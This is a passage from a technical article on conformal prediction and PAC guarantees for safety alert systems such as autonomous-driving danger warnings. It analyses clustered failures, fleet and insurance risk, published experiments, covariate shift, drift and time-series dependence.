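With E(S) fixed, any dependence that makes a first miss less likely must increase the expected number of later misses. Clustering therefore helps someone for whom the first miss is disastrous, such as a driver who would not survive it, and harms someone who can withstand one miss but not several.

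Insurance mathematicians usually take the second view. Dhaene and Denuit (1999), in *The Safest Dependence Structure Among Risks*, show that mutual exclusion, where possible, minimises the stop-loss premium, the expected amount by which total claims exceed a fixed limit. The last column of the table is a stop-loss premium with a limit of one miss, and the structure that is "safest" by this measure is also the one in which a miss is certain.

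The other extreme is risks that all rise and fall together. Yin and Zhu (2016), in *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums*, give a new proof that such risks have the largest sum in convex order. If loss is a convex function of the total, so that each further failure adds at least as much loss as the last, no other dependence with the same individual risks has a higher expected loss. For equally probable failures, the worst case is therefore that either all of them happen or none do.

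If twenty cases each have a 5% chance of failure, they can depend on each other so that no two ever fail together, because their probabilities add up to exactly 100%. With more than twenty such cases, some failures must sometimes coincide. According to *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022), the safest dependence structure then keeps the number of failures at its average, or at the whole numbers on either side if the average is not whole. For 1,000 cases at 5%, exactly 50 fail every time.

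The union bound is useful only if the individual probabilities are small. To keep the probability of any miss among 20 dangers at 5% under every kind of dependence, the engineers need a marginal failure probability of 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% per danger, which takes 399 dangerous calibration examples. If all the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, the system misses nothing when the highest of all n + 20 scores belongs to a calibration case. This happens with probability n/(n + 20), which reaches 95% at n = 380. Allowing for arbitrary dependence therefore requires only 19 more examples.

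Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for i.i.d. data. A conformal method with error level ε is right on all N new cases with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, and under mild conditions the probability approaches this value as the calibration set grows. For a 95% chance of being right on all 20 cases, the formula allows an ε of 0.256%, barely above the union bound's 0.25%. Engineers who want no misses in an entire scene can often do better by calibrating on whole scenes.

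### A thousand dangers at 5%

For 1,000 dangers and k = 100, Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ 100) ≤ 1,000 × 5% ÷ 100 = 50%.

Under independence the probability is less than one in a billion. The gap is large because the Chernoff bound shrinks exponentially with the number of cases, whereas Markov's bound depends only on the ratio of k to N. Markov's bound also allows a 50% chance of 100,000 misses in a million dangers. Without independence, adding cases does not by itself bring the observed failure rate closer to 5%.

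The probability of 100 or more misses reaches 50% if misses come exactly 100 at a time, compared with only 5% if the system misses either every danger or none. A threshold on forecast scores can behave this way. Suppose that in every run of 1,000 dangers, 100 chosen at random share one score, drawn from the top tenth of the usual distribution, and the other 900 have independent scores from the lower nine tenths. Each danger still has a one in ten chance of a score in the top tenth, so its score, considered alone, follows the usual distribution. If the cut-off is set so that 5% of dangers score above it, the shared score is above it half the time. The system then misses all 100 dangers that share the score, and otherwise it misses none.

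The worst case is slightly milder if the engineers set the cut-off at the highest of 19 independent calibration scores. The probability of at least 100 misses is then ten times the realised failure rate p, capped at 100%, which averages 44% over calibration sets. When the shared cut-off was the only source of dependence among the dangers, the probability was 14%.

Some knowledge of how pairs of cases are related would lower the limit considerably. If every case fails with probability exactly 5% and the average correlation between two failures is 0.01, the variance of S is

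47.5 × (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 522.

Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability of 100 or more misses to 522/(522 + 50²), or 17%. With no correlation, the limit is 1.9%. But the calibration examples come from different scenes, so they contain no information about correlation within a scene. The engineers would have to measure that correlation on complete scenes.

### A certified rule on dependent cases

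These bounds also apply to a rule with a PAC guarantee. Suppose the calibration examples are i.i.d., and each test case, taken singly, has the same distribution as they do and is independent of the calibration set. Fixing the calibration set then fixes the cut-off without changing the distribution of test case j. For every j,

P(F<sub>j</sub> = 1, given the calibration set) = p.

With confidence 1 − δ, the PAC guarantee implies that each test case fails with probability at most ε, that the expected number of failures in N cases is at most Nε, and that the probability of k or more failures is at most Nε/k. These bounds hold even if the test cases are identical copies of one another, because the proof of the guarantee does not involve the test sequence.

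When cases are dependent, the rule no longer implies that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. If a fixed system has a 5% chance of missing each danger, the number of misses in 1,000 independent dangers has a standard deviation of 6.9. If the system has the same 5% chance but misses either all 1,000 dangers or none, the standard deviation is 218.

A PAC guarantee on the failure rate needs only the conditions above, and the driving example in Luo and colleagues' paper meets them. Luo and colleagues rule out statistical learning guarantees for correlated test cases and conclude that a conformal guarantee is better than none. However, correlation rules out only PAC learning as they define it, which requires test failures to be independent.

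Suppose two teams have the same 59 dangerous examples and both set the cut-off at the highest score. One team publishes a PAC certificate and the other a conformal guarantee. Their cars sound exactly the same alerts, so the misses in any scene are also the same, including any clusters. Only the published claims differ:

| Claim about the same cut-off | Expected misses in 1,000 dependent dangers | Probability of 100 or more |
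|---|---|---|
| Averaged over calibration sets | At most 16.7 | At most 17% |
| For the calibration set in hand, with 95% confidence | At most 50 | At most 50% |

The averaged limits are lower because the average failure rate is only 1/60, while the PAC certificate has to hold for nearly all calibration sets the team might have drawn.

The data and the alert rule thus determine the joint behaviour of the failures, whichever guarantee is used. Dependence in the data can make failures correlated, but it does not always do so. Luo and colleagues partly recognise the role of the data, but they go too far when they write that failures are "inherently correlated" if the test data are. For example, two moments on one road share a speed limit, but the misses may still be independent if the speed limit has no bearing on the forecast's errors.

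They also suggest that the PAC guarantee may be necessary for a user who cannot accept all cases failing together, however small the probability, but it would not satisfy such a user. Even if failures were independent and each case had a 5% chance of failing, there would still be a chance of about one in 10<sup>26</sup> that 20 cases all failed. A PAC certificate also does not make failures independent. For example, if a lorry hides a cyclist for a whole scene, a certified system can miss every danger in it.

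### Picking one moment from each scene

The probability that a test case fails also depends on how someone picks the case. Suppose 95% of scenes hold one dangerous moment, which the system always catches, and 5% hold 20 dangerous moments, which it always misses. An engineer who draws one dangerous moment from each scene finds a failure rate of 5%. But 100 typical scenes contain 95 + 5 × 20 = 195 dangerous moments, and the system misses 100 of them, or 51%.

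Both figures are correct, but the 5% weights all scenes equally and the 51% weights all dangerous moments equally. A conformal guarantee calibrated on one random dangerous moment per scene applies to a new moment drawn the same way, because marginal exchangeability holds. It does not hold for the second danger in a scene, because only the bad scenes have one and the system always misses it. The bound E(S) ≤ Nε therefore fails too, since it requires each of the N cases to have a failure probability of at most ε.

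The procedure in Luo and colleagues' driving experiments can give either result. They drew one trajectory at random from each scene, and their algorithm kept it only if it was dangerous. Suppose there are 100 scenes with 20 trajectories each, and that 95 scenes have one dangerous trajectory while the other 5 have 20. The engineers would expect to keep 4.75 examples from the 95 scenes (95 × 1/20) and 5 from the others. The 5 bad scenes would supply 51% of the calibration examples, matching their share of all dangerous trajectories, and the method would have to lower the cut-off to reach 5%.

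Suppose instead that the bad scenes have 20 trajectories because they are crowded, and the quiet scenes have only one. Every draw then yields a danger, the bad scenes account for 5% of the examples, and the system can miss half of all dangers without violating its guarantee. Real scenes differ in how many road users they contain, so the guarantee in these experiments is for a random trajectory from a random scene, given that it is dangerous. That may not be the guarantee that a driver in heavy traffic cares about.

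Engineers can avoid the discrepancy by giving every moment the same chance of selection. Suppose each scene has m moments, and they pick one at random from each calibration scene. For a random moment of a new scene, the conformal guarantee gives

P(dangerous and missed) ≤ ε × P(dangerous).

Multiplying both sides by m shows that the expected number of missed dangers per scene is at most ε times the expected number of dangers. The misses may all fall in a few scenes, but over many systems and scenes, the long-run fraction of dangers missed is at most ε.

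A similar problem arises when people look only at cases that interest them. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe researchers who follow up only the drug candidates with high predicted effects. The prediction intervals for those candidates may be wrong far more often than the intervals overall. Likewise, an operator who reviews only scenes with many alerts could find a miss rate well above 5% there. For exchangeable data, they prove that it is valid to apply the same selection rule to the calibration cases and calibrate only on the selected ones, provided the rule does not depend on the order of the cases.

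### One driver or a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues argue that correlated failures matter less to an individual driver than to a fleet operator. Their argument depends on the assumption that a driver will rarely face more than one collision.

The argument is sound for someone who meets exactly one danger. With N = 1, a failure has no other cases to be correlated with, so only the marginal failure probability matters, apart from the effect of which calibration set the manufacturer drew.

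But the guarantee is about dangerous situations, which are much more common than collisions. In the nuScenes experiments, the calibration split had 105 trajectories, each from a different 20-second scene, and 50 to 70 of them counted as dangerous. These scenes may be busier than ordinary driving, but under any similar definition a driver would meet many dangerous situations over the life of a car.

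The correlation matters to such a driver, but clustering may help. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet 20 dangers, and 1,000 missed alerts are expected in total. About 642 drivers experience at least one miss if each driver's misses are independent, compared with only about 50 if each driver gets all misses or none. If one miss is enough to kill, clustering therefore reduces deaths. The comparison is less clear if a driver can recover from one miss and learn not to rely on the system.

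The marginal guarantee also describes the risk to a driver who has no experience with the system yet. Under complete clustering, every case in a run has the same outcome, so a driver who has just had one missed alert can be certain that the next will be missed too. Dependence within one driver's cases often has a lasting cause, such as a daily route past a blind junction, and a driver who knows about the junction cannot take 5% as a personal risk.

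For the fleet, much depends on whether different cars fail for the same reason. The operator's expected number of misses is Nε regardless, so if every miss costs the same, the average bill doesn't depend on the correlation. Clusters within a scene also average out when a fleet drives through enough independent scenes. Suppose the system misses either all 20 dangers in a scene or none, with p = 5%:

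| Fleet's exposure | Standard deviation of the miss rate | Chance that the rate reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scenes, 1,000 dangers | 3.1 percentage points | 10% |
| 5,000 scenes, 100,000 dangers | 0.3 percentage points | Negligible |

The large fleet's miss rate is more predictable than the small fleet's, and far more predictable than that of any of its individual drivers. Clustering is a bigger problem here for the individual driver than for the company, the reverse of Luo and colleagues' ranking.

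A larger fleet does not reduce the risk from a cause that all its cars share. A snowstorm can degrade every forecast in a city, and a faulty software update can affect all cars overnight. The calibration set is another shared cause, since the whole fleet uses the same cut-off. In the extreme case, where a common fault makes every car miss its next danger, a fleet of 100,000 cars has the same 5% chance of total failure as a fleet of ten. Luo and colleagues' concern about simultaneous failures is justified here, but the risk comes from the common fault rather than the size of the fleet.

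### Can insurance absorb the clusters?

For users who cannot tolerate large variations in the number of failures, Luo and colleagues suggest financial tools such as insurance. Insurance can compensate the injured and protect a company from ruin, but it does not reduce the number of missed dangers. It also works best when there are many roughly independent losses, because their total is predictable, and correlated failures make that total harder to predict.

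Suppose an insurer pays one unit for each miss and covers a fleet that will meet 1,000 dangers. At a 5% failure probability, expected claims are 50 units. If misses are independent, a reserve of 67 units is enough with 99% probability. If they all happen together or not at all, expected claims are still 50 units, but the insurer needs a reserve of 1,000 units to be 99% sure of meeting every claim. A reserve of 100 units would fall 900 short if the misses happened. The stop-loss premium above that limit is 5% × 900 = 45 units, or nine tenths of the expected claims.

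The insurer can recover most of the benefit of pooling by covering many fleets that fail independently. With 100 such fleets, each with a 5% chance of total failure, there is a 99% probability that no more than 11 fail, so a reserve of 11,000 units is enough, or 110 per fleet instead of 1,000. But if all 100 manufacturers bought the same forecasting model, a flaw in it could make all the fleets fail together, and the insurer would again need close to 1,000 units per fleet.

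## Do failures cluster in practice?

The bounds for dependent cases allow anything from evenly spread failures to failures that all occur together, so only data can show how a real system behaves. Luo and colleagues write that failures in their driving experiments were "not highly correlated", and they see strong evidence that simultaneous failures do not occur in practice. Their experiments cannot support this, because they prepared the data in a way that broke up any clusters before they counted the failures. Direct measurements on grouped text data have found slight to strong correlations between failures.

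### The driving and grasping experiments

Luo and colleagues tested their warning system on the 952 scenes of nuScenes and on about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each from Lyft. They used an off-the-shelf forecasting model, Trajectron++, to predict how the traffic would move. They pooled one trajectory from each scene, shuffled the trajectories, and split them into a calibration set and a test set. They averaged the results over 100 such splits.

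The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and was within one or two percentage points of the target. The grasping experiment also used 100 random splits, and its miss rates matched their targets.

Randomly shuffling the examples makes them exchangeable, whatever their original order, so the average miss rate must stay within the conformal bound unless the code contains a mistake.

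### A variance that the shuffle determines

The evidence on clustering is the variance of the miss rate across the 100 splits. Luo and colleagues make their claim for both driving datasets but tabulate variances only for Lyft. The values range from 0.00096 to 0.0024, which they call very low.

At a target of 6%, the variance of 0.0014 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a test set with a miss rate of 2% or 10% would not have been unusual.

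We can also calculate the variance expected without clustering on the road. The calibration and test splits were the same size, so we assume that each test set, like each calibration set, held about 50 dangerous examples. At a 6% target the algorithm then uses the third highest calibration score, and the marginal failure probability is 3/51, or 5.9%. Independent misses at that rate would have a variance of 0.0011. The shared cut-off raises this to 0.0022, by the beta-binomial formula.

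| Target | Variance in Luo and colleagues | Variance expected from shuffling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 0.00075 |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 0.0015 |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 0.0034 |

The published values are higher than expected at two targets and lower at three, which is not surprising with only 100 splits and an approximate count of examples.

The right-hand column uses no driving data. If the roughly 100 dangerous examples in the pool all have different scores, a random shuffle makes every ordering of them equally probable, so the number of misses follows the beta-binomial law whatever the scores are. Scores from a single snowstorm, from 100 unrelated days or from random noise would all give the same variance. A system that missed either every danger in a test set or none would have a variance of about 0.055, but shuffling makes that pattern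 practically impossible, however strongly the dangers depend on one another on the road.

Drawing one trajectory per scene had already removed the dependence between trajectories from the same scene, the kind that matters most for a driver. A parked lorry that hides a cyclist for a whole scene can add only one miss to such a test set.

Luo and colleagues say that users need not worry much about correlated failures "as long as the test samples are not inherently highly correlated". But they preferred a conformal guarantee because it covers several snippets from one scene, and those are correlated. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the case for which they recommend the method.

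### What random splits can check

Random splits can be used to study how coverage varies with the choice of calibration set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports results from 1,000 random splits of nuScenes with a target coverage of 90%. The ordinary conformal method met the target on average, but it satisfied the stricter criterion, which applies to each calibration set separately, in 55% of splits. The Beta law predicts a figure close to one half.

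A split that keeps the original order can give a very different failure rate from a random split. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) discusses a program that finds names in text. Its developer calibrated it on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500. The failure rate on that test set was 9.4%, against a target of 5.0%. When the developer pooled the 1,500 scores and split them at random 200 times, the average failure rate was 5.0%.

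There were 47 failures, where 25 were expected. If the original calibration and test examples had been exchangeable, the standard deviation would have been about 6, so the excess is hard to attribute to chance. But as Noonan notes, clustering may not be the cause, since the test texts may have been harder.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also uses random splits, setting alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot by averaging over 32 random permutations of its recorded runs. It reduces each run to its highest score, which at least avoids treating neighbouring moments as separate examples. The paper warns that deployment data tend to be correlated in time, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for them.

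### Failures in their original order

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) kept their data in order and tracked the failure rate over time. In one experiment, they predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a target failure rate of 10%. Their baseline method recalculated its cut-off each day from the previous 1,250 trading days but kept its nominal level fixed. They measured its failure rate in moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years, and plotted it beside a simulated sequence of independent failures.

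With independent failures, the failure rate in any one window would have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The baseline's rate varied much more widely than that of a simulated sequence of independent failures, while a version that adjusted its level after each outcome stayed within the simulated sequence's range. The baseline's predictions for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès show four of the twelve shares they examined, chosen because the baseline clearly failed on them, so we cannot tell from the plots how common such episodes are.

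Their other experiment predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. They arranged the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone, to imitate the order in which results arrive on election night. If failures were independent, coverage over windows of 300 counties would have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, but the baseline's coverage fell far below 90% when the time zone changed. Shuffling all the counties would have made the sequence exchangeable and removed these runs of failures.

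A run of failures in one series can reflect normal variation or a change in the distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a temperature forecast calibrated in mild weather and tested just after a sudden heat spike. The spike looks like a change in the distribution over one summer, but over many years heat spikes are part of the normal mixture, and the long-run failure rate could be right even though failures come in bunches.

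Kotla (2026), in *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, tested a fixed cut-off on data from 19 drivers' cars in the 2023 Italian Grand Prix. For each driver, a model predicted the ratio of engine speed to road speed, which rises when the wheels slip. The cut-off was the 95th percentile of the model's errors in the first half of the race. In the second half, 23.4% of errors exceeded it instead of the expected 5%, ranging from 19.4% to 28.5% across drivers.

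Every driver's errors were correlated over time, which Kotla considers a plausible cause of the high rate. However, clustering alone should leave some drivers below the 5% target and others above it, and all 19 had rates about four to six times the target. A more likely cause is that Kotla fitted each driver's model to the same half of the race that supplied the calibration errors, so the cut-off was probably too low from the start. Changes during the race, such as tyre wear, could also have raised every driver's rate.

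*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision monitor for simulated driving, the closest recent counterpart to Luo and colleagues' system. The monitor uses two vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to judge whether a planned path would end in a collision. The researchers kept each traffic scenario's frames entirely in the calibration data or entirely in the test data. With a target miss rate of 10%, a single cut-off for unsafe frames missed 22.5% of them with one model and 19.5% with the other.

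Marques and colleagues compare such results with a beta-binomial interval. If frames were exchangeable, 856 unsafe frames for calibration and 2,489 for testing would give the miss rate a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so rates near 20% would be almost impossible. But all 40,455 frames in the study come from only 30 scenarios. If the unsafe test frames were split evenly among ten scenarios, missing all of them in two scenarios would produce a 20% miss rate. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their frames are correlated and that the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones. These effects cannot be separated using an overall miss rate, but miss rates for each scenario would at least show whether a few scenarios account for most of the misses.

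### Failures in groups

Noonan measured clustering directly by checking how often two cases from the same group both score above a cut-off. If a share p of all cases is above the cut-off and the correlation between two cases in a group is ρ, then when one case is above the cut-off, the other is too with probability p + ρ(1 − p). The last column of the table applies this formula to Noonan's estimates.

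| Cases and groups | Share above the cut-off | Correlation within a group | Chance for a second case after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in one document | 5% | 0.027 | 7.6% |
| Sentences in one document | 10% | 0.037 | 13% |
| Questions about one paragraph | 10% | 0.064 | 16% |
| Partial solutions to one problem | 10.9% | 0.495 | 55% |

The 14,041 sentences, from 946 documents, are the best evidence about conformal failures because Noonan scored them with the name-finding program's nonconformity score. Shuffling the document labels gave much smaller correlations, so the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance. The language models' partial solutions are weaker evidence because the original system's score is not public and Noonan had to use a substitute.

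A correlation of 0.027 is small, but it is much larger than the 0.001 produced by a shared cut-off based on 1,000 calibration examples. Its effect also adds up over a long document. For 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents, Noonan's figures imply that the variance of the number of failures at a 5% rate is 1.69 times what it would be under independence, which raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to 9.0 failures. This increase is modest, and far smaller than it would be if whole groups failed together.

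The correlation between the scores themselves can be close to zero even when high scores cluster, so engineers who want to know whether failures cluster have to count failures. For the questions about one paragraph, the correlation was −0.003, even though high scores clearly came in groups. Noonan explains how this can happen with an invented pair of scores between 0 and 1 that are equal half the time and add up to 1 the other half. Their correlation is zero, but if one score is above 0.9, the other is too with probability 50%, compared with 10% for independent scores.

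### Counting misses in whole scenes

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Marques and colleagues report how many dangers their systems missed in each scene. Luo and colleagues' datasets could supply these counts, because most scenes contain several trajectories. The engineers would calibrate as before, on one random trajectory from each calibration scene, and fix the cut-off. They would then keep every dangerous trajectory in the test scenes and record how many dangers each scene contained and how many the system missed.

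Suppose each of the 150 test scenes in nuScenes had four dangers, which makes 900 pairs of dangers within scenes. At a 5% miss rate, the system would miss both dangers in about two pairs if its failures were independent, and in 45 if it always missed either all the dangers in a scene or none. The experiment could easily distinguish these extremes. But a correlation of 0.05 between failures in the same scene would produce only about four such pairs, so detecting clustering that weak would take many more scenes.

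Noonan's method uses the same counts and allows for scenes of different sizes. For each scene, the engineers multiply the number of dangers by the overall miss rate, p, to get the expected number of misses, and subtract this from the actual number. They square these differences, add them up, and divide by the total number of dangers times p(1 − p). The result is about 1 if failures are independent. If every scene has 20 dangers and the system always misses all or none of them, it is about 20. To estimate the uncertainty, the engineers should resample whole scenes and repeat the calculation, because resampling single dangers would break up the clusters.

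Some tests use only the order of failures within a series. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts how often a forecast interval fails in nearby hours and compares this with a random arrangement of the same failures. For example, if a system misses two of 20 successive dangers, a random arrangement has a 10% chance of putting the two misses next to each other. This comparison keeps differences in failure rate between series from being counted as clustering over time. But for a warning system, those differences are part of the risk. If the system missed all 20 dangers in a scene, this test would show no clustering, because 20 misses among 20 dangers can be arranged in only one way.

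Other designs allow at most one failure in each episode. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) ends each robot run at the first state that a human observer judges unsafe and calibrates on those states. Its miss rate is a share of unsafe runs, so failures cannot cluster within a run, though several runs could still fail for the same reason.

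A continuous recording may have no natural scenes. For a fixed cut-off on such data, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, estimate how much the failure rate should vary. They cut the calibration record into consecutive blocks, calculate the failure rate in each, and multiply the variance of these rates by the block length. Call the result σ². For independent failures it is close to ε(1 − ε), and persistent errors make it larger. The standard error of the failure rate on the next N cases is then

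σ × √(1/n + 1/N).

Suppose a system with a 10% target fails on 15% of 1,000 cases after calibration on 1,000. If failures were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points and the excess would be strong evidence of a fault. If the variance estimated from blocks, σ², were ten times as large, the standard error would be 4.2 points and 15% would be within the range of ordinary variation. The method assumes that the process does not change over time and that dependence between cases fades fairly quickly as they get further apart. When dependence lasts very long, Zhai and colleagues show that the failure rate no longer follows a normal distribution, even in large samples. They then repeat calibration and testing on successive blocks of past data to see how far the rate typically strays.

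## What remains when calibration and test cases are not exchangeable?

The conformal guarantee holds even when failures cluster, as long as each test case on its own is exchangeable with the calibration set. A change in the distribution invalidates it, for example if engineers calibrate the system in summer and drivers use it in winter.

Dependence can also break exchangeability if it ties a test case to some calibration cases more than to others. For example, if the calibration set is the past hour of the same journey, the next moment will resemble the last few minutes of that hour more than the first few, even if driving conditions in general never change.

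A PAC guarantee does not cover test cases from a different distribution either, because it limits only p, the failure rate on new cases from the calibration distribution.

### More driving at night

The system described earlier missed half of all dangers at night and none by day. When 10% of dangers happened at night, its failure rate was 5%. Suppose the manufacturer sells the same car in a country where 40% of dangers happen at night. The failure rate becomes 40% × 50% = 20%, although night dangers and day dangers are each the same as before.

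Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) repairs the guarantee by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, the frequency of its input among new cases divided by its frequency among calibration cases. Here a night danger has weight 40%/10% = 4 and a day danger has weight 60%/90% = ⅔.

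Let A be the total weight of the calibration cases that score at least as high as the new case, T the total weight of all calibration cases, and w the weight of the new case. The system stays silent only if

(A + w)/(T + w) ≤ ε.

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rank count. The proof is also similar to the one for exchangeable cases. Suppose we can see all n + 1 dangers but don't know which one is new. Under exchangeability each is equally likely to be the new one, whereas under covariate shift each one's probability is proportional to its weight. The system misses the new danger only if that danger is among the highest-scoring cases that together carry at most a share ε of the total weight, so the probability of a miss is at most ε.

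Suppose the engineers have 100 dangerous examples, 10 of them at night, and night dangers always have higher forecast scores than day dangers. The ordinary method sets the cut-off at the fifth highest score. It misses 5 in 11 night dangers, which is 18% of all dangers in the new country. With weights, a new night danger has 4/104 of the total weight, or 3.8%. One night example with a higher score would raise the share to 7.7%, so the system stays silent only if the new score is the highest. The weighted method therefore misses 1 in 11 night dangers, or 3.6% of all dangers.

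Separate cut-offs for night and day would protect against any change in the mix, even if the engineers did not know the ratio. But with only 10 night examples, the alert would sound for every danger at night.

The weights only have to be right up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels in the formula. This makes them easier to estimate from unlabeled inputs. The engineers can train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier estimates that an input is new with probability g, they use g/(1 − g) as its weight.

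Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift by sampling some test cases more often than others. At a target failure rate of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction failed on 17.8% of shifted cases. Weighting reduced the rate to 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers, although the theorem covers only known weights. One classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input came from the shifted data, which would have made the input's weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 99%.

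Weighting also makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

For the 100 driving examples, this is 100²/200 = 50. In the wing data, failure rates varied about as much from split to split with weighting as with the ordinary method on the reduced number of examples.

### A PAC guarantee under covariate shift

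The weighted guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, show on four datasets that weighting spreads the realised failure rate more widely around its target. They also prove a bound for a fixed calibration set. If the likelihood ratio is known and never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

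p ≤ ε + B√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) + 2C√(B/n),

where p is now the failure rate on the shifted cases and C is a constant whose value they do not give. For the night example B is 4. At 95% confidence, the middle term alone takes about 56,000 examples to fall to five percentage points. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound makes no use of the small variance of rare failures.

Rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics, needs far fewer examples. The engineers keep each calibration example with probability equal to its weight divided by B. The kept examples are i.i.d. from the new distribution, so the exact binomial calculation applies and 59 are enough for a (5%, 5%) guarantee. In the night example, they would keep every night danger and one in six day dangers. They would need to start with about 59 × 4 = 236 examples to end up with 59, of which about 24 would be night dangers and 35 day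 dangers.

### Drift of an unknown kind

Engineers often know that conditions are changing but not how. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage in terms of the total variation distance between distributions. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If the share of dangers that occur at night rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.3.

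Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the test case, and let Z<sup>i</sup> be the same sequence with calibration case i and the test case swapped. The engineers choose a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before they see the data. These weights express how much they trust each case and are not likelihood ratios. With d for total variation distance, the probability that the test case fails is at most

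ε + [w<sub>1</sub>d(Z, Z<sup>1</sup>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>d(Z, Z<sup>n</sup>)] / (1 + w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>).

The proof is short when all weights are 1. Among any n + 1 scores, at most a fraction ε rank high enough to be a miss. So if we pick one of the n + 1 cases at random and swap it into the last position, the last case is a miss with probability at most ε. Undoing the swap changes that probability by at most d(Z, Z<sup>i</sup>), and averaging over i gives the bound.

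If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds, whatever weights the engineers chose. The distances can also be measured between the sequences of scores instead of the full data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this using the fact that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the distance between their distributions. Traffic can therefore change a great deal without weakening the guarantee, provided the forecast scores of dangerous situations keep the same distribution.

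For independent cases, d(Z, Z<sup>i</sup>) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the test case. Even with a slightly sharper version of this rule, the night example gives a limit of about 55% on the failure probability, although the true probability was 18%. A more direct argument lowers the limit to 35%, because all the calibration cases in this example have the same distribution, and replacing only the test case's distribution can add at most 0.3 to the probability of a miss.

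The bound is more useful for slow drift. Suppose the cases are independent and the distance from the test distribution grows by at most 0.01 percentage points with each step into the past. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound on the extra failure probability is 10 percentage points. Now let the weight shrink by a factor ρ with each step back. Barber and colleagues show that the extra failure probability is then at most

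2c/(1 − ρ),

where c is the drift per step. For ρ = 0.99 this is 2 percentage points, so engineers who want a true 5% guarantee can run the weighted method at 3%. They cannot discount the past much faster. At ρ = 0.9 the bound falls to 0.2 points, but the new case then carries a tenth of the total weight. This is more than 5%, so the alert would always sound.

The effect of a sudden change lasts longer. If a software update k dangers ago altered all forecasts, the extra failure probability is at most ρ<sup>k</sup>. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 dangers and 5 after 300.

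Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a target failure rate of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction failed 14.8% of the time and the version with ρ = 0.99 failed 11.0% of the time. When they shuffled the readings, the ordinary method failed only 10.1% of the time, because random shuffling hides drift as it does clusters.

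### Dependence that fades with time

The swapping bound does not suit most time series. Neighbouring cases resemble each other, so swapping the newest case with an old one creates two visible breaks in the sequence, and d(Z, Z<sup>i</sup>) may be large even without drift.

Theorists instead assume that the process is stationary, which means that its joint distributions do not change over time, and that the dependence between cases weakens as they get further apart. They measure this dependence with the mixing coefficient β(τ), which is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and the future, with τ cases left out between them, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The process is called β-mixing if β(τ) approaches zero as τ grows.

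For example, suppose the forecast score stays the same from one danger to the next with probability 90% and otherwise takes a fresh random value. The scores on either side of a gap are independent unless the score stayed the same throughout, so β(τ) is 0.9<sup>τ+1</sup>. With 50 dangers left out, β(50) is about 0.5%.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that split conformal prediction keeps nearly its usual guarantee for stationary β-mixing data, without any change to the method. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, later found a sharper bound. For a model trained on separate data that scores each case by itself, the next case fails with probability at most

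ε + τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ).

This holds for every τ, so the engineers can use the τ that gives the lowest bound. In the example with persistent scores, the lowest bound with 999 calibration cases is 5.9 percentage points above the target, at a gap of about 50. With 9,999 cases, the excess is at most 0.8 points.

Each term in the bound comes from one step of the proof. Leaving out τ neighbouring scores moves the cut-off by at most τ places in the ranking, which accounts for τ/(n + 1). The two stretches that remain are nearly independent, so putting the later one first hardly changes their joint distribution and adds at most 2β(τ) to the bound. Like the swap, this reordering brings a different case into the last position.

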